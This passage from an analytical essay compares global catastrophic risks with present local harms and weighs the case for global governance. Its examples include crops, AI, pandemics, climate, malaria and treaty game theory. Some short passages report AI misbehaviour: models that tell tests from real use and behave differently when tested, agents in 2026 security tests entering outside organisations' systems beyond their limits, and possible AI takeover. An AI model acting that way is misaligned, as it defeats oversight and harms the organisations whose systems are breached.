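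The argument against growing one variety everywhere is stronger, but it also applies to conventionally bred crops. Taleb and colleagues illustrate it with the Irish potato famine of the 1840s, which predates genetic engineering. In 1970, a fungus destroyed about 15 percent of the American maize harvest because most of the crop shared a trait, introduced by conventional breeders, that made it vulnerable. Growing more varieties would protect against this danger whether or not any of them were genetically modified.

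The precautionary rule would also have a drawback, because it would block golden rice. Scientists developed this crop to supply vitamin A, whose deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries. Taleb and colleagues answer that vitamin supplements and fortified food can do the same job. That depends on how many children those programmes reach.

On present evidence, modified crops have global reach but no demonstrated route to global harm. The conclusion would be different for a gene drive, which fits Taleb and colleagues' description much better than modified maize does. A gene drive is a genetic change that scientists design to spread through a wild population by passing itself to nearly all offspring.

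### Which AI harms are local and which could be global

Grey and Segerie divide the causes of harm from AI into misuse by people, misalignment (systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) and systemic effects, such as the concentration of power. Most documented harms are local. The public AI Incident Database lists more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, including car crashes, leaks of personal data and unfair decisions about jobs and loans.

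Some of Grey and Segerie's examples of catastrophic risk are also closer to local harm. A cyberattack that crippled one nation's banks would be a disaster, but other countries could send money and technicians. The harm would become global if the same attack worked on banks everywhere. An engineered pandemic would threaten the whole world from the start, though AI would then be one cause of a familiar kind of harm. The most extreme possibility is that advanced AI systems permanently take control from humanity, which would be a form of ruin.

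Copies of one model may fail in the same way because they have the same learned parameters, and this is most dangerous when something triggers the failure in all of them at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use copies that make a dangerous error on one prescription in a million, and each hospital processes 1,000 prescriptions a day. If unusual details of a patient trigger the error, about one error occurs each day across all the hospitals. But if the trigger is something all the hospitals encounter together, such as a particular date or a newly released drug, the error can occur in all of them on the same day.

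Buying AI models from different companies may do less to prevent shared errors than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models and found that, on one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Similar training data and methods may explain part of this. But a developer that discovers a fault can often correct every copy it controls at once, which is impossible with reactors or crops. Copies that people download and run themselves are harder to correct.

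### How likely experts think an AI catastrophe is

More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It concluded that AI systems in early 2026 lacked the abilities needed to escape human control altogether, but were improving in relevant areas, such as working for long periods without supervision. It also found that experts disagree widely about how likely such an escape is.

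The same report describes an evidence dilemma. Capabilities change faster than researchers can study their effects, so governments may choose useless measures if they act early or act too late if they wait. Tests before release have also become less reliable, because models can increasingly tell a test from real use and may behave differently when tested.

Opinions differ widely on how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median estimate was a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, put the chance at 10 percent or more. Researchers who worry about the subject may have been more willing to answer. Estimates also depend on how fast people expect AI to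 progress, as the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey showed.

In 2026, AI agents taking part in security tests entered the computer systems of outside organisations. These incidents show that a failure in one company's test can cause harm elsewhere, and that developers do not always keep their agents inside the limits they set. But the harm was far from global, and people were able to investigate and respond, so the incidents are only slight evidence about the probability of a permanent loss of control.

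Sceptics have serious arguments. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly and keep people in charge of risky decisions. They distinguish a system's capability from its power to affect the world, which depends on the access people give it. They also distrust numerical estimates of the probability of extinction because there is no record of similar events and no tested theory to derive them from, though this objection applies equally to very low estimates.

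Their argument about access is strongest where law and liability slow adoption, as in medicine. It is less reassuring about software, where companies can give agents wide access within months. But even fast adoption would not show that an AI system could overcome everyone trying to stop it, a claim that still depends mainly on theory.

The evidence on climate change and advanced AI is weak in different ways. People know that climate change is under way and disagree about how bad it could become, while for AI they also disagree about whether the worst outcome is possible at all. For AI, a high rating for severity and a high rating for ignorance are therefore partly the same judgement.

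### Ratings

Only climate change clearly has all three features. Advanced AI has them if its worst outcomes are possible. Large asteroids do not have all three, because how often they strike is fairly well known.

| Hazard | Global severity | Prone to extremes | Evidence on frequency or likelihood | Evidence on consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid over 1 km | High | High | Good | Weak |
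| Asteroid of 2024 YR4's size | Low; could destroy a city | Low | Fairly good | Fairly good |
| Climate change | High at strong warming | High | Good for warming, weak for collapse | Weak at strong warming |
| Nuclear reactors | Low, unless many fail together | Medium; fat tail but limited reach | Fairly good | Fairly good |
| Modified crops now on sale | No known mechanism | Medium, through growing one variety everywhere | Weak for unforeseen global harm | Fairly good for food safety, weaker for ecosystems |
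| Everyday AI failures | Low | Medium, through shared models | Fair; reporting is incomplete | Fair |
| Future advanced AI | Possibly high; disputed | Possibly high; disputed | Weak | Weak |

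## How global risks compare with local harms happening now

A harm's priority depends on its weight, meaning how much it matters, and on how much of it a further dollar or hour of work would remove. A hazard can therefore be severe, extreme and poorly understood without being the one a government should deal with first.

Suppose one hazard causes a million expected deaths a year, and spending an extra $1 billion would cut them by 0.1 percent. A second hazard causes 100,000, but the same money would cut them by 5 percent.

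Larger hazard: 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 lives saved a year

Smaller hazard: 100,000 × 0.05 = 5,000 lives saved a year

The larger hazard has ten times the weight, but spending the money on the smaller one does five times as much good. Asteroids over a kilometre across are a real example of such a larger hazard. Astronomers have already found nearly all of them, so further searching can remove only the small risk that remains.

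### Break-even probabilities

Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, according to the World Health Organization (WHO). The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a catastrophe that killed 10 percent of them would kill 820 million. The two cause the same number of expected deaths if the yearly probability of the catastrophe, p, satisfies

p × 820,000,000 = 610,000, so p ≈ 0.0007, or 0.07 percent

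The table shows the same calculation for road crashes, which kill about 1.2 million people a year, and for measles. The measles death toll is for 2025 and comes from Africanews' *Measles deaths hit historic low, WHO warns of vaccine gaps* (2026).

| Local harm | Deaths a year | Break-even probability | As odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road crashes | 1,200,000 | 0.15% a year | 1 in 680 |
| Malaria | 610,000 | 0.07% a year | 1 in 1,340 |
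| Measles | 72,000 | 0.009% a year | 1 in 11,400 |

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 9 percent, and experts put it at 20 percent. These come to about 0.12 and 0.29 percent a year if the risk is spread evenly over the period. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite a higher forecast from users of the website Metaculus, who put the chance of a 10 percent fall in population at 33 percent, or about 0.5 percent a year. All three annual rates are above the break-even rate for malaria, but the superforecasters' rate is below the break-even rate for roads.

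There have been too few global catastrophes in history to settle the comparison. In the past thousand years, perhaps only the Black Death killed a tenth of humanity within about five years. One event in a thousand years suggests a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, but is consistent with an annual risk anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180.

The sum assumes that the catastrophe kills exactly 10 percent, and it leaves out larger disasters, the later deaths when no region can help another, and any loss to future generations. It also leaves out the harm to people who survived malaria. Most of the 282 million cases in 2024 were not fatal, but people often lost weeks of work or school. Most of those who died were children under five, who lost more years of life than an average adult would. If each malaria death takes away 60 years of life and each death in the catastrophe takes away 40, the break-even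 probability rises to 0.11 percent.

The death toll also leaves out the deaths that current efforts prevent. WHO's *World Malaria Report 2025* (2025) estimates that the world averted a million malaria deaths in 2024, mostly in Africa, though rising incomes and urbanisation probably helped. A government that moved money out of existing malaria programmes could therefore cause many more deaths than the current toll suggests.

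### A cost-benefit case that counts only people now alive

Break-even probabilities compare how much harms weigh, but comparing priorities also requires estimating what prevention costs and how much it achieves. Shulman and Thornley try to do this for the United States without relying on longtermism, the view that improving the distant future should be a major moral priority. They object that governments could use that view to impose extreme burdens on living people for tiny reductions in extinction risk, and that voters would never accept this. Their calculation has six steps.

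1. A global catastrophe is an event that kills at least five billion people.
2. Toby Ord puts the chance of disaster over a century at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the combined chance is 1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 17 percent, which comes to 1.85 percent a decade.
3. Since the population will stay below nine billion for the decade, a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of it. An American's chance of dying in one within ten years is about 1 percent, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
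4. A set of measures including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens and research on AI safety would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. It would lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
5. This would save an average of 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, they are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years.
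6. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, for a benefit of $517 billion.

The measures would then be worth their cost even if we gave no weight to future generations or foreigners. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefit five times as large.

### How much depends on the risk estimates

AI accounts for more than half of the combined risk. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that Ord's figure for AI relies on a survey of machine learning researchers that tells us little about whether AI is an existential risk. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that small changes in wording led to implausible changes in researchers' answers to an earlier survey. The nuclear figure depends on the assumption that a full-scale war would kill five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke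 from burning cities blocked the sunlight, and some scientists doubt that the effect would be so severe. The total of 17 percent is also nearly twice the probability that the superforecasters gave for a much smaller catastrophe.

The conclusion holds even if these figures are somewhat wrong. For the benefits to living Americans to cover the measures' cost, the measures must lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.077 percentage points, about 4 percent of the estimated risk for the decade. If the true risk is ten times lower, they must remove 42 percent of it, which is a lot to expect. That share falls to 17 percent with the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent.

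The assumed reduction of 0.1 percentage points has even less support than the risk estimates. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that, as far as anyone can tell, resemble ours. They judge that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This is plausible, but no record is likely to confirm or refute it.

Their case for preventing pandemics has better evidence behind it. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If pandemics that bad come once a century, cutting the yearly chance from 1 to 0.8 percent is worth

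0.002 × $16 trillion = $32 billion a year

The proposed pandemic measures cost slightly less than this and make up more than nine-tenths of the itemised costs. The case for most of the spending therefore doesn't depend on forecasts about AI, nuclear war or any other unprecedented event, though it still depends on achieving that cut of a fifth.

The value assigned to a life matters as much as the probabilities. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) criticises Posner's calculation for the Brookhaven collider as fragile. Posner valued a life at $50,000, based on what people would pay to avoid very unlikely deaths, and then doubled the total as a rough allowance for future generations. At $50,000 each, the 181,500 American lives would be worth only $9 billion, far less than the measures cost. But a 1 percent risk of death per decade is not remote, so the usual government values are more suitable.

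### Bed nets or catastrophe prevention

Preventing a catastrophe can look cheap or expensive, depending on what else the money could do. Counting everyone in the world, lowering the chance of five billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves five million lives on average. At a cost of $400 billion, that is $80,000 per life. With the more optimistic reduction of 0.5 percentage points, it is $16,000 per life.

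This is much better value than American road safety, where the government may spend millions of dollars to save one life. But if bed nets and other malaria measures can save a life for about $5,000, as charity evaluators estimate, they do several times more good per dollar than the whole set of catastrophe measures, at least until everyone who needs them has them. Malaria programmes could not spend $400 billion at that price, and the best catastrophe measures may be much cheaper than the average. Still, on these figures, the money for preventing catastrophes should come from less effective domestic spending before it comes from malaria programmes.

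### Measures that help before any catastrophe

Some measures reduce both global risks and current local harms, so they don't require a choice between the two. Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, starts from evidence that most people care little about the distant future. In one study, people discounted lives saved a century from now at 8 percent a year, which means they valued saving one life today as much as saving about 2,200 lives then.

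Baum therefore recommends measures with benefits that people already want. Insulating buildings saves money and cuts emissions, and a better public health system helps with outbreaks of every size. Food stockpiles can help after a regional drought or a worldwide harvest failure. He borrows the term "mainstreaming" from disaster management, where planners add protection to work already under way, for example by preparing for storm surges while redesigning a town.

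Baum thinks such measures could probably deal with a large majority of the total risk, but he only surveys examples and calls for later research to measure the share. People who choose a precaution for its benefits in ordinary times may also make it the wrong size. A grain reserve large enough for one country's drought, for example, would run out quickly if harvests failed everywhere.

Other measures still conflict with present needs because they require large sacrifices and bring few immediate benefits. Baum's examples include giving up a promising technology, permanently blockading islands to keep out disease, and immediate nuclear disarmament, which might lead to more small wars. He thinks such measures may be justifiable only by their effect on the distant future.

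### The objection from justice

Present harms often fall on people who are already poor. About 95 percent of malaria deaths in 2024 were in WHO's African Region. The region, with 16 percent of the world's population, had almost 40 percent of measles deaths in 2025, according to Africanews. In low-income countries, 57 percent of children received a second dose of measles vaccine, compared with 91 percent in high-income countries. Many people think these children have a stronger claim to help than people who might die in a catastrophe that may never happen.

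One reason for this view is that the victims of present harm are identifiable. A doctor can name the child she is treating, but someone who buys 10,000 bed nets will never know which children would have died without them. Identifiable victims are therefore a reason to favour treatment over prevention, and much of the work against local harms is prevention, like the work against global risks.

Inequality is a more serious problem for the cost-benefit case. The method values lives by what people would pay to reduce their own risk, and poor people have less to pay with. A poor country's government using this method would value its citizens' lives at much less than the American figure of $7 million. Preventing the same global catastrophe would then seem less worthwhile in the countries least able to survive it.

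Cremer and Kemp ask who decides what counts as an existential risk. They say the field's most influential approach defines existential risk by the loss of future value, and would count a permanent halt in technological progress as a catastrophe even if people lived in a fair and sustainable society for a billion years. They think few people share this view. The main research centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and very wealthy donors provide much of the funding.

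Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative view may be correct. They want researchers to study the risk of mass death or extinction separately from the ethics of which futures are best, and they want more people to help decide which risks are worth taking. Their criticism applies most strongly to claims about humanity's lost potential, and much less to preventing 820 million deaths, which almost any moral view would favour. But people who share that aim may still disagree about how to achieve it, for instance whether to make advanced AI safer or to stop building it.

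Jones (2023) asks in *Beyond 'Error and Terror'* who causes global harm and who bears the burden of preventing it. The richest tenth of the world's population produced 52 percent of carbon emissions from 1990 to 2015, while the poorest half produced 7 percent. Some climate policies have added to the unfairness. Governments have displaced poor communities to build hydroelectric dams, and subsidies for ethanol fuel have diverted crops and raised food prices.

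Jones thinks policies can reduce global risks and injustice together, and she is not asking for less work on those risks. She also thinks that ignoring justice makes agreement harder. In her account, rich countries' refusal to offer poorer ones enough help contributed to thirty years of disagreement over climate change.

### Whether a catastrophe would hurt the poorest most

Defenders of work on global risks reply that a catastrophe would also hit the poorest hardest. Jones provides good evidence of this for climate change. The most exposed countries tend to have low incomes and small emissions, and many owe so much that they have to borrow again to rebuild after a storm.

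The same would be true of a worldwide food shortage. If food prices doubled, a family that spends 60 percent of its income on food would need 120 percent to buy the same meals and would go hungry, while one that spends 10 percent would need only 20 percent. Even if enough food remained for everyone, the poorest could starve because others outbid them.

The reply does not hold for every hazard. A nuclear war would first kill people in the targeted cities, many of which are in rich countries, and human extinction would kill everyone. Jones covers only climate change in depth and calls for research on the links between justice and other global risks.

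Even where the poorest are most at risk, it matters how a government tries to protect them. Shulman and Thornley discuss refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. These might prevent extinction but would do almost nothing for most people alive today, rich or poor. A stock of vaccines that reached every country would help them much more.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm

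Critics also say that warnings about future disasters draw attention away from present ones. The dispute has been especially sharp over AI. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called for people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. These harms include biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in 2024. The February experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

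In each experiment, one group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. In the last experiment they rated all three.

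As expected, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If these headlines distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
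| Likelihood (scale of 1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact (scale of 1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

Significance levels in the table are corrected for the large number of hypotheses. Only the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment fits the distraction claim, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

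This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people dismiss immediate harms. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in treating it as proof that the distraction claim is untrue. Participants answered after reading a few headlines once, and months of news coverage could have a different effect. They could also rate every danger highly, since a high rating for one did not require a lower rating for another.

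A parliament with limited time for AI legislation, or a foundation with a fixed budget, cannot give full attention to both catastrophic risks and present harms. Hoes and Gilardi report how concerned people are, but not how institutions divide their money and time. To find out whether work on catastrophic risks displaces work on present harms, researchers would need to follow institutions' funding, staff and legislation over several years.

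## What the case for global risk governance needs besides the three factors

According to premise 4, only global action can reduce some of these risks. This does not follow from the other three premises, because a harm can be severe, extreme and poorly understood while one government has the power and the motive to prevent it. The government of a country that hosts the only dangerous collider is an example. Similarly, if spending $400 billion on preventing catastrophes is worthwhile for living Americans alone, as Shulman and Thornley calculate, the United States should spend the money whatever other countries do.

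A case for global institutions has to show that countries acting separately would do too little, or could not do the job at all.

### Why each country leaves the work to others

Protection from many global harms is a global public good. Each country is therefore tempted to free-ride, or let others pay, as the economist Scott Barrett explains in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). A national government can solve this problem at home by collecting taxes, but there is no world government to tax countries.

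Suppose 100 equal countries share one danger. Any of them can spend $3 billion a year on prevention, and each contribution lowers the expected damage by $1 billion in every country, or $100 billion in total. The table shows one country's yearly gain in billions of dollars.

| Other countries that contribute | If this country contributes | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 50 | 48 | 50 |
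| 99 | 97 | 99 |

Whatever the others do, a country is $2 billion better off if it doesn't contribute. If all 100 countries reason this way, they gain nothing, although each could have gained $97 billion. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. According to Barrett (1999), if countries face such a choice only once and each decides for itself, they will not achieve the common good.

Signing a treaty does not remove the temptation, because nobody can force a country to join or stay. Barrett therefore argues that agreements must be self-enforcing, so that members do better by staying than by leaving. In the example, if k countries contribute, each of them gains (k − 3) billion dollars.

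- With three members, each breaks even.
- With four, each gains $1 billion. If one left, the other three would only break even and would have no reason to continue, so leaving gains it nothing.
- With five, each gains $2 billion. But a country that leaves while the other four continue gains $4 billion, so it leaves.

Only the treaty with four members is stable. Each contribution gives the world a net benefit of $97 billion a year, so this treaty produces $388 billion of a possible $9,700 billion, or 4 percent.

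Real countries can do better than this, because they deal with each other repeatedly and can punish cheating. Punishment is easiest in trade, where a country can put a tariff on the cheat's goods alone. By contrast, a country that responded to cheating on emissions by polluting more would harm everyone. Barrett adds that public goods are easier to supply when countries are unequal. If one country received 40 percent of the benefit in the example, it would gain $40 billion from its own $3 billion contribution, so it would contribute without any treaty.

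Cooperation is also easier if countries know where the danger begins. Barrett (2013) finds that treaties can easily prevent a climate catastrophe if countries know the threshold that triggers it and the benefits of avoiding it are high relative to the costs. Suppose a disaster would cost each of 100 countries $50 billion and will happen unless they all contribute $3 billion to prevent it. A country that expects the others to contribute would save $3 billion by staying out but lose $50 billion, so it contributes.

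Now suppose nobody knows the threshold, and one country's absence raises the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point. Staying out then costs that country an expected $0.5 billion and saves it $3 billion. Every country has the same reason to stay out. Barrett (2016), in *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe*, identifies conditions in which rational players guarantee a catastrophe even though avoiding it is in their collective interest. Weak evidence about a danger can therefore make cooperation harder, even if all countries agree the danger is serious.

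### When one careless country is enough

Free-riding leaves the world with too little protection. For some hazards, one country's carelessness can also undo every other country's precautions. Suppose 100 countries each have a laboratory that handles a virus capable of causing a pandemic, and each laboratory has a 0.1 percent chance of releasing it each year.

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095, or 9.5 percent a year

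Ninety-nine countries then cut their risk to 0.01 percent, but standards in the last one slip until its risk is 5 percent.

1 − 0.9999⁹⁹ × 0.95 ≈ 0.059, or 5.9 percent a year

Most of the remaining risk comes from one country. The others can't reduce that risk by spending more on their own laboratories, so they would do better to pay for improvements in that country or persuade it to accept inspections. If that country also cut its risk to 0.01 percent, the total would fall to 1 percent.

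### Which tasks belong at global level

Under subsidiarity, a task moves to a higher level only if governments lower down lack the motive or the power to do it well. A country can cut its own emissions, but it has less reason to because most of the benefit goes to other countries. It has a strong motive to prevent a leak from a foreign laboratory but no authority over that laboratory.

Even for a global hazard, most tasks can stay at lower levels. In a pandemic, local clinics recognise the disease and national governments decide whether to close schools. But sharing samples and genetic data has to happen worldwide, because a vaccine maker in one country may need a virus found in another.

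Some risks are best governed at the regional level. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) describes a UNESCO programme with four regional tsunami warning systems, which cover the Pacific, the Indian Ocean, the Caribbean, and the north-east Atlantic and Mediterranean. UNESCO's mandate also includes a global system, but none existed when the paper was written. Since most tsunamis do their damage within one ocean, good regional systems may make a global one unnecessary.

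### Three kinds of global public good

Barrett distinguishes global public goods by how countries' efforts combine. Suppose three countries make efforts of 5, 3 and 1.

Sum of efforts: 5 + 3 + 1 = 9

Weakest link: the smallest effort, 1

Single best effort: the largest effort, 5

One more unit of effort from the first country raises the sum to 10 and the best effort to 6, but the weakest link stays at 1. One more unit from the third country raises the weakest link to 2 but leaves the best effort unchanged. An institution that asks every country for the same contribution would waste much of the money when the outcome depends on the best effort or the weakest link.

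Limiting climate change depends on countries' combined efforts, so a treaty has to share the cost and discourage free-riding. Barrett thinks the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did neither well, because it gave key countries little reason to join and members almost no reason to comply. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, gives countries a reason to join by restricting trade in the banned chemicals with those outside the treaty. Barrett counts it among the greatest successes so far, but also among the relatively easy ones.

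Eradicating smallpox required every country to eliminate it, since one infected country could reinfect the rest. The task force's preface suggests that eradication may have been possible only because of a break in Sudan's long civil war, which WHO had no authority to stop. When a global good depends on every country's success, an institution needs money and staff to help the countries least able to do the work themselves.

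Deflecting an asteroid requires a single best effort. One successful mission protects everyone, and a large country might pay for it alone. Other countries would still want a say, because a mission that only partly succeeded could move the impact from one country to another.

| Kind of good | Example | What an institution has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | Cutting emissions | Share the cost and make free-riding expensive |
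| Weakest link | Eradicating a disease | Help or inspect the country doing least |
| Single best effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Agree who acts, who pays and who is liable |

Preparing for a pandemic involves three kinds of collective effort. Inventing a vaccine depends on the single best effort, finding outbreaks early depends on the countries with the weakest health systems, and a common stockpile grows with every contribution. One agency with one set of powers is unlikely to suit all these tasks.

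A harm's global reach can even make protection against it easier to obtain. Barrett observes that the vaccine industry produced effective vaccines for diseases that affect the whole world, but not for those that threaten only the poorest countries. Rich countries protect themselves when they pay for a vaccine against a global disease, and other countries can then use it.

### What severity, dependence and poor knowledge each justify

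Severity is a reason to spend more, but it can weaken the case for a treaty. In the example with 100 countries, suppose the danger is ten times as severe, so that each $3 billion contribution is worth $10 billion to every country. Each country would then contribute out of self-interest, without a treaty, although a small or poor country may be unable to raise the $3 billion.

The second factor, dependence, is a reason to build barriers against the spread of harm, such as quarantine or spare equipment with a different design from the main system. A country can build many of these barriers alone. But the links that spread harm also carry help, so countries that close their borders to travellers benefit from agreeing beforehand to keep food and medicine moving.

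Poor knowledge is the most direct reason to work together. Research results are a global public good, because once one country has measured a danger, the others do not have to repeat the work. If the inhabitants of world B shared their records, they could compare small accidents and near misses from all 100 regions.

In *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016), the American legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argues that the inability to learn from experience is a stronger reason for precaution than uncertainty is. For example, a country can try a new food additive whose effects are very uncertain and withdraw it if people fall ill, but there is no second attempt after a catastrophe that ends civilisation. Wiener also warns that careless precaution can itself create catastrophic risks.

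### Why governments neglect rare catastrophes

In a tragedy of the commons, people who share a resource each have a reason to overuse it. Societies can learn from experience to prevent this, as fishing communities have done by limiting their catch. Wiener uses "tragedy of the uncommons" for the neglect of catastrophes so rare that nobody has experience of them to learn from. He names three causes.

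- Unavailability: people judge a danger by how easily they can remember an example, so they overlook one that has never happened.
- Mass numbing: concern does not keep pace with the number of possible victims.
- Underdeterrence: the prospect of punishment is too weak to make people careful.

To illustrate underdeterrence, suppose a company with $1 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The company cannot pay more than it owns, however harsh the law is.

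Expected damage: 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

Expected payment: 0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million

A $10 million safety system that removed the danger would be worth a hundred times its cost to society, but the company would lose $9 million on average by buying it. The law therefore has to require the system before an accident, because no lawsuit afterwards could recover the loss.

Unlike free-riding, these causes of neglect would affect even a country that received the whole benefit of prevention, and they might affect the officials of a world government just as much. A national law could also require the safety system. Wiener's explanation is a good reason to design institutions that look for rare dangers, but national institutions could do much of that work.

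Interviews with policymakers fit parts of this explanation. In *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people between late 2019 and 2020 who all worked on AI or biotechnology. They included civil servants from the British government, the US Congress, the UN and the European Commission, as well as people from civil society and companies.

Many interviewees doubted existing arrangements. A UN official responsible for health security said in early 2020, "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". An epidemiologist explained that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because governments treat each emergency as an unpredictable exception. Another interviewee compared legislators to single parents with three jobs, who can only think about the next thing. The director of a non-governmental organisation warned that strict rules in one country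 may lead companies to move elsewhere.

The interviewees were more hopeful about what individuals could do. One had helped a congressional staff member change a few words in a directive, which sent a significant amount of money to research on ethics. He said the member of Congress neither cared about the subject nor understood it. Another said that the phrase "global catastrophic risk" scares senior leaders and that "tail end risk mitigation" might fit their existing ideas better.

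Nathan and Hyams found their 16 interviewees through trusted contacts and recommendations, and do not claim that they represent policymakers in general. They usefully distinguish dangers that officials overlook because they are busy from dangers that persist because states compete for money and military power. Better wording and small reforms may help with the overlooked dangers, but will do much less where a powerful government gains from the present arrangement.

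### Gaps in the present arrangements

In 2019, Rhodes and Kemp mapped the international rules for eight hazards, and for inequality and ecological collapse, which they treat as causes of vulnerability. They found no central body with the power to foresee global catastrophes or coordinate the response. Some details have changed since then, especially for AI.

| Hazard | What existed | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
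| Chemical weapons | A ban, an inspectorate with about 500 staff and a yearly budget of about €70 million | Unclear exceptions for police use |
| Biological weapons | A ban and a support unit of three people | No inspections to verify compliance |
| Climate change | UN treaties and a large scientific panel | Weak enforcement and no plan for tipping points |
| Cooling the planet artificially | Non-binding decisions and a treaty on military use | Almost no binding rules for civilian use |
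| Supervolcanoes | Research networks, including 80 observatories in 33 countries | No responsible global body and no common alert levels |

Greater dangers do not necessarily receive more governance. Rhodes and Kemp estimate that a supervolcano erupts about once in 17,000 years, far more often than an asteroid large enough to cause a global catastrophe strikes. Yet the arrangements for monitoring asteroids are better. Part of the reason may be that people can deflect an asteroid but cannot stop an eruption, so a warning of an eruption is less useful to governments. That does not excuse the lack of plans for feeding people after an eruption.

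Even where treaties exist, they concentrate on average outcomes. Rhodes and Kemp note that the climate treaties have no mechanism for responding rapidly to an approaching tipping point. Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape (2026), in *A system under stress*, make the same criticism about a possible collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry heat northwards. Governments coordinate a response when an asteroid's chance of impact exceeds 1 percent, but have nothing comparable for the currents, although Mineur and colleagues consider that risk far higher. They work for a foundation that campaigns for stronger global governance, but Rhodes and Kemp found the same gap.

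### Tail risk treaties

One proposal for closing this gap is the tail risk treaty. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (2020), the original version of Rhodes and Kemp's chapter, describes it as an agreement that rapidly increases action when early warning signs of a catastrophe appear. For example, countries might agree now that each would cut its emissions by a further fixed share if the Atlantic currents weakened by a certain amount.

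This is attractive because governments may promise to pay for an emergency that seems unlikely, even if they refuse to pay today. A clear trigger could also act as the known threshold that makes cooperation easier in Barrett's analysis. But the real tipping point would stay uncertain, and false alarms could be common. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance in any year that a tipping point is near. The warning system detects it 90 percent of the time, and gives a false alarm in 5 percent of the years when none is near.

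Real alarms: 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009 a year

False alarms: 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 0.050 a year

Only about 15 percent of alarms would be real. A government facing a large bill could truthfully say that the latest alarm was probably false, and it would still have the same reason to let other countries pay.

The case for global risk governance also depends on how quickly a response can reduce harm. Weitzman argued against a "wait and see" approach to climate change because emission cuts made after a warning appears may come too late. New precautions can slow a disease outbreak within weeks, so a treaty with automatic triggers seems more promising for pandemics than for the climate.

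### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after the Covid-19 pandemic, but postponed the hardest part, an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). Under PABS, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and get access to the resulting vaccines, tests and medicines. Countries cannot ratify the agreement until they settle the annex, according to Deutschlandfunk's *WHO-Chef Tedros fordert Ratifizierung von Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026).

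The annex tries to make cooperation worthwhile for both sides. Rhodes and Kemp recall that influenza sample sharing broke down in 2006 and 2007 after Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples, fearing that companies would use them to make vaccines it could not afford. WHO responded with an influenza framework that includes stocks of vaccines and treatments for developing countries.

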